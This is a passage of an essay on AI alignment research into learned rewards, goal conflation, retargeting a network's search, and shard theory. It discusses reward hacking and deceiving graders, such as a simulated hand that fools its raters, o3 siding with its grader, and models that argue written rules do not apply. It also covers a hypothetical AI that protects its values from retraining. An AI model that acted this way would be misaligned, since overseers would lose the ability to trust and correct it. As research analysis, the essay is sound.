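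Byrnes's agent passes DISTINCT, PREDICTIVE and CAUSAL because the code compares plans by how desirable they are. It mostly passes INDEPENDENT, since learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, for example, changes a person's beliefs but not their desires. It does worst on GENERAL, because the demon's crude edits can make the same plan attractive or unattractive depending on how the agent thinks about it. The human brain also changes the weights by design, adding points to plans that involve food when a person is hungry and subtracting them when the person is full.

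Designers would also have to decide how long the demon should keep working. The longer it works, the more closely the agent's desires fit the reward function, including the reward function's mistakes, which the agent learns to exploit. If it stops early, the agent keeps the desires it has so far, and these may generalise badly to new situations. Byrnes offers no solution and thinks ordinary methods against overfitting won't help. These methods favour simple ideas over complicated ones, but "don't be misleading" may be no simpler than "don't get caught being misleading".

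### An evaluator that contains beliefs

Designers often can't write an evaluator, so they train one on people's choices. But a choice reflects both what someone wants and what they believe will lead to it. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant has to distinguish these cases to choose between cooking more vegetables and looking for a healthier ice cream.

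Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage a small confusion of this kind can do. Their example has three states:

- In the *common state*, the reward is 0. Trying to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- The *instrumental goal* has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The *terminal goal* has a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

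People want the highest average reward per step, and the agent achieves this by always moving on. Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one in each of the others. The average reward is (100 − 1)/102 ≈ 0.97.

Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it assigns the instrumental goal a reward of M/20, or 5, because people approve of reaching it.

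| Policy | Average according to the learned reward | Average according to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | (100 + 5)/102 = 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 5 | −1 |

The agent stays at the instrumental goal forever, which is the worst it can do by the true reward. The learned reward function still assigns 100 to the terminal goal and 5 to the instrumental one, but the agent can collect the 5 at every step and the 100 only rarely.

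Marklund and colleagues define the *degree of conflation* β by writing the learned reward, up to a change of scale and starting point, as

(1 − β) × r + β × V,

where r is the true reward and V is the *value* of a state, which also counts the rewards that should follow from it. They prove that for any fixed lower limit on β, however small, the agent ends up stuck if M is large enough and ε small enough.

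They also prove that a standard way of learning rewards can produce the most extreme case. A person picks the better of two short clips that start in the same state, and the method assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. But people may also consider how promising the final state is. If they do, and each clip is a single step, the shared starting reward cancels and their choice depends only on the value of each clip's final state. The method treats this value as reward. Given enough comparisons to link all the states, it learns V exactly, apart from a constant.

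The result about learning V holds for other environments, but the proofs that the agent gets stuck cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. They expect trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. A 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge fits this. The agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. With a reward function learned from people, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

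Two other examples are hypothetical. An AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively might learn that getting a patient to hold off washing for a minute is good. A cured patient leaves, so the therapist could get more reward by arranging one-minute successes forever. An AI whose users want it to shut down might get reward for each step towards shutting down, which would give it a reason never to finish.

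Defining the evaluator on the world model does not prevent any of this. People comparing clips in the lamp room would probably prefer one that ends with the agent's hand on the switch, because they expect the lamp to come on. An evaluator that learned from these choices could score a hand on the switch as good in itself. If someone then disconnected the switch, the evaluator would still give that position a high score, though people would no longer prefer it. The agent might then keep its hand on the disconnected switch, even with an accurate model of the room and no interest in the tape.

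Such an evaluator passes DISTINCT but fails INDEPENDENT, because a belief about what leads to light has become part of the goal. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by rewarding progress towards a state and penalising the agent for moving away from it, so that staying put brings no reward. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method that adds rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. But the method needs a reward function that already describes the ends, and people's choices don't provide one.

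### Finding the goal and replacing it

A designer who has an already trained network could try to change its goal from the inside. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this "retargeting the search". The proposal in Wentworth (2022), *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, has three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept of whatever the designer wants it to pursue, such as what the user intends.
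2. Find the internal search process that works out how to reach a goal.
3. Connect the search to that concept.

Retargeting relies on two assumptions: that the network has a suitable concept, and that it has learned a search process that works for many different goals. If both hold, retargeting would turn the picture agent into the lamp agent. It would keep its knowledge of the room and its ability to plan, but would press the switch instead of taping the camera. The habit agent has no search process to retarget, so it would keep pulling the dead lever.

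A critic in the discussion of Wentworth's proposal doubts that capable networks will contain such a search. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then most of the work is generating good plans to compare. If the network learned to generate plans for its old goal, giving the search a new goal will not be enough to redirect it. Another commenter gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose search depends on specialized knowledge of how to win. If someone retargeted it to maximize its number of pawns, its table of won and lost endgames would be useless.

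Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. In a maze, for example, one can estimate the distance to any destination by ignoring the walls. Wentworth also argues that highly specialized systems would not be general enough to pose the greatest danger. This answers the objection about Stockfish better than the one about generating plans. A fairly general agent might still know many more tricks for some goals than for others, and would then pursue its new goal less competently.

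The critic and Wentworth also disagree about whether retargeting would work on a person. Wentworth thinks it would, because a colleague whose job has included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and planning April Fools' jokes must have some search process that accepts new goals. But he adds that people mostly act from memory without using this process, and that someone whose search always had the same goal would be quite unlike a normal human. Retargeting therefore creates a single-minded agent even if training did not.

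A search often calls itself to solve smaller problems. For example, to light a lamp, an agent may first search for a way to reach the switch. Wentworth would replace only the goal of the outermost search, which the other searches serve. But if the agent has several searches that serve different contextual values, there is no outermost search, and replacing one goal leaves the others in place.

Researchers have not yet demonstrated this kind of edit. The false cheese in the maze network probably changed the network's representation of where the cheese was, not its goal.

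Byrnes's middle case makes the second step easier, because engineers already know where the desires are. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) proposes finding the agent's concept of human flourishing and making it highly desirable. According to Byrnes, the agent would have no reason to deceive itself about how much flourishing there is. Someone who wants to save the moon from a supervillain would not be satisfied with believing that a paper circle taped to the ceiling is the moon. Byrnes also raises the harder question of how anyone would know that the concept is human flourishing and not a person saying the words "human flourishing". An engineer who inspects the picture agent faces the same choice between the variable for the lamp and the variable for its image.

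*The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that a network's concepts for what we care about may also be very fuzzy. Wentworth expects that engineers would often have to express the target in terms of the network's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and would have to retarget repeatedly during training so that a badly aimed agent never becomes capable. Wentworth does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

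### Training values that refer to the world

Designers could also give up the utility function and try to train contextual values that refer to the right things. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) describes how this might produce an AI that makes many diamonds. Diamonds stand in for human values because they are easier to define. The AI in the story kills everyone, but Turner still counts the story as a success because it addresses only whether developers can choose what an AI cares about.

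Turner's story goes roughly like this:

1. The AI learns about the world from a large amount of recorded data and from imitating people, which gives it a concept of diamonds before it gets any reward.
2. Trainers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other things, such as sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. It learns something like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it".
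3. Harder tasks follow, such as mazes and chess, with a diamond at the end of each. Every task strengthens the diamond shard, while skill at mazes gains mostly from mazes. Trainers also offer the AI two diamonds for certain or a 50 percent chance of five, and reward the gamble, which yields 2.5 on average.
4. The AI comes to understand its own training. It foresees that losing interest in diamonds would mean fewer diamonds, so it protects its values from further change.
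5. Its shards reach an agreement. A shard for looking at diamonds might otherwise make the AI admire one nearby and miss the chance to get 100 elsewhere. Getting the 100 first serves every shard that cares about diamonds, so the AI rewrites itself to act consistently.

The last step ends with what Turner calls a "globally activated utility function". Giving up the utility function may therefore only postpone it, and the AI, not its designers, would decide what goes into it. Designers could influence it only through the shards that exist when the agreement takes place. Turner lists several things that could go wrong before then. For example, an AI that believes it is a robot may value being near diamonds, then discover that it is a program running on many servers. It is unclear what "near" would mean to it then.

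In the discussion, Wentworth objects to the second step. He argues that human trainers make systematic mistakes, so a shard that pursues whatever they actually reward, mistakes included, earns more reward than one that pursues diamonds. He cites a case in which people were supposed to reward a simulated hand for grasping a ball. The hand learned to hover in front of the ball, which made them think it was grasping the ball.

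Turner replies that the AI has a concept of diamonds from the start but has never seen its trainers' mistakes, so the first updates will use that concept. Turner imagines only 50 to 1,000 early judgements, and thinks that a few errors would just make the diamond shard a little weaker. Wentworth answers that the AI only needs to pick up some simple pattern in the errors, not understand the whole process behind the judgements.

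The dispute depends partly on how a small advantage in training affects a shard's final strength. Suppose trainers in the lamp room judge 1,000 attempts from the camera feed, and a reflection fools them 20 times. The picture shard matches their judgement all 1,000 times, and the lamp shard matches it 980 times. If each match adds the same amount of strength, the picture shard ends up 1,000/980 ≈ 1.02 times as strong as the lamp shard. If each match multiplies strength by 1.2, it ends up 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38 times as strong. The two-shard agent described earlier taped the camera once its picture shard was more than four times as strong as its lamp shard, so it would press the switch in the first case and tape the camera in the second.

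Turner leaned towards something like the first rule and Wentworth had suggested the second, though Wentworth later said that little depended on the exact rule. Long training on varied data, or any competition in which the best-fitting shard wins outright, would also favour the picture shard. Neither Turner nor Wentworth has measured which rule describes real networks, but researchers could do this in small networks by deliberately adding errors to the rewards.

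Quintin Pope takes a position between them, expecting the AI to end up with many slightly different diamond shards, some of which favor cut and polished stones because people do. Turner sees this variety as an advantage because the more shards bargain over the AI's decisions, the more likely it is that one of them values the right thing. Wentworth points out that the shards would share most of their errors because they learned from the same trainers. If so, a plan that exploits an error in one shard will often exploit the same error in all of them.

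Wentworth also doubts that an AI rewarded for approaching diamonds would make any. It might only want to be near them, and could even come to dislike diamonds that are far away. Wentworth would instead reward it for the number of diamonds in existence. Turner expects the AI to extend its values, much as a person can want to build something enormous in space without ever having been rewarded for it. That is possible, but it relies on how the AI generalizes in the case where Turner's story most depends on predicting it.

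### Stating the goal in words

A language model can take its goal from a sentence such as "get the lamp lit; a picture of a lit lamp does not count". This is close to a text version of Hibbard's specification. Language models now do much of the matching that Hibbard left unexplained, and they can usually explain the difference between a lamp and a picture of one.

An agent can understand the sentence without pursuing it. The text is outside the network, where anyone can read or change it, but training determines how it affects the agent's choices. There are at least two possibilities: the sentence could set the agent's goal, or the goal could be reward, with the sentence serving as evidence about what a grader will reward. Both kinds of agent obey the sentence in ordinary use, and both would start keeping the lamp dark if the sentence were changed to ask for that. Changing the sentence is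 therefore a weaker test of CAUSAL than changing an internal goal.

Changing the agent's beliefs about its grader, as in the o3 experiment, could show whether the agent pursues the stated goal or uses the sentence stating it only as evidence about the grader. If the agent learned that the grader checks only the camera, it would still press the switch in the first case but would tape the camera in the second. During training, o3 increasingly sided with its grader, which is a reason to run this test on any model before relying on its stated goal.

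Other experiments suggest that a stated goal is one of several influences on a model's behavior, and that it can lose its effect even when its wording stays the same. Arghal and colleagues told a model to reach a square, but it sometimes went to fetch a useless key first. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for breaking written rules, and the models learned to argue that the rules did not apply.

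A further problem arises when the goal is stated in vague words, such as "human flourishing", and the agent considers a future unlike anything in its training. Byrnes argues that a person would decide whether such a future counts as flourishing by imagining it and noticing whether it seems good, so their judgment always depends on their own values. An AI has only its learned associations with the phrase, and these may conflict. Language models already give sensible answers about strange futures, but Byrnes attributes this to the amount of science fiction in their training text. One commenter counters that models can reason from moral intuitions absorbed from text and later training, and that these need not be worse than ours. The disagreement can't be settled until models face situations that no one has written about.

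Engineers can write a program that asks a language model for several plans, asks it to predict what each would lead to, asks it in a separate step how well each prediction fits a stated goal, and carries out the plan with the best score. The program would have a distinct evaluator that scores predictions and determines what happens, but the same trained network would write the plans, the predictions and the scores. If the network's goal were its grader's approval, it could leave the switch out of its plans or predict that the tape will light the lamp.

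### If agents do not want reward

The doubts about trained agents can also support the opposite conclusion, that these designs may be little needed. Ring and Orseau's problem arises for an agent that values its reward. If training rarely produces one, as Turner argued in 2022, designs that take reward out of the utility function protect against an agent that hardly anyone will build. Byrnes extends this to agents with built-in planners, whose desires need not be about reward either. A commenter on Byrnes's essay notes that much of the analysis of wireheading starts by assuming that the agent maximizes future reward. That assumption may hold for planners that engineers design to maximize reward, but using reinforcement learning does not guarantee it.

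This is a good reason not to treat wireheading as the default outcome of all training on reward, but a weaker reason to set the designs aside. Turner has since withdrawn the premise that agents learn about reward too late to want it, and evidence from o3 suggests that, at least in that model, reward-seeking increased with more training. Byrnes also expects continued training to shift an agent's desires towards what the reward function mistakenly rewards, even if the agent never thinks about reward.

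The picture agent tapes the camera even though it doesn't value reward, and Hibbard's proposal is also a remedy for such agents. If trained agents turn out not to value reward, designers will have less need to protect the reward signal, but they will still have to make sure that the agents value the lamp and not its image.
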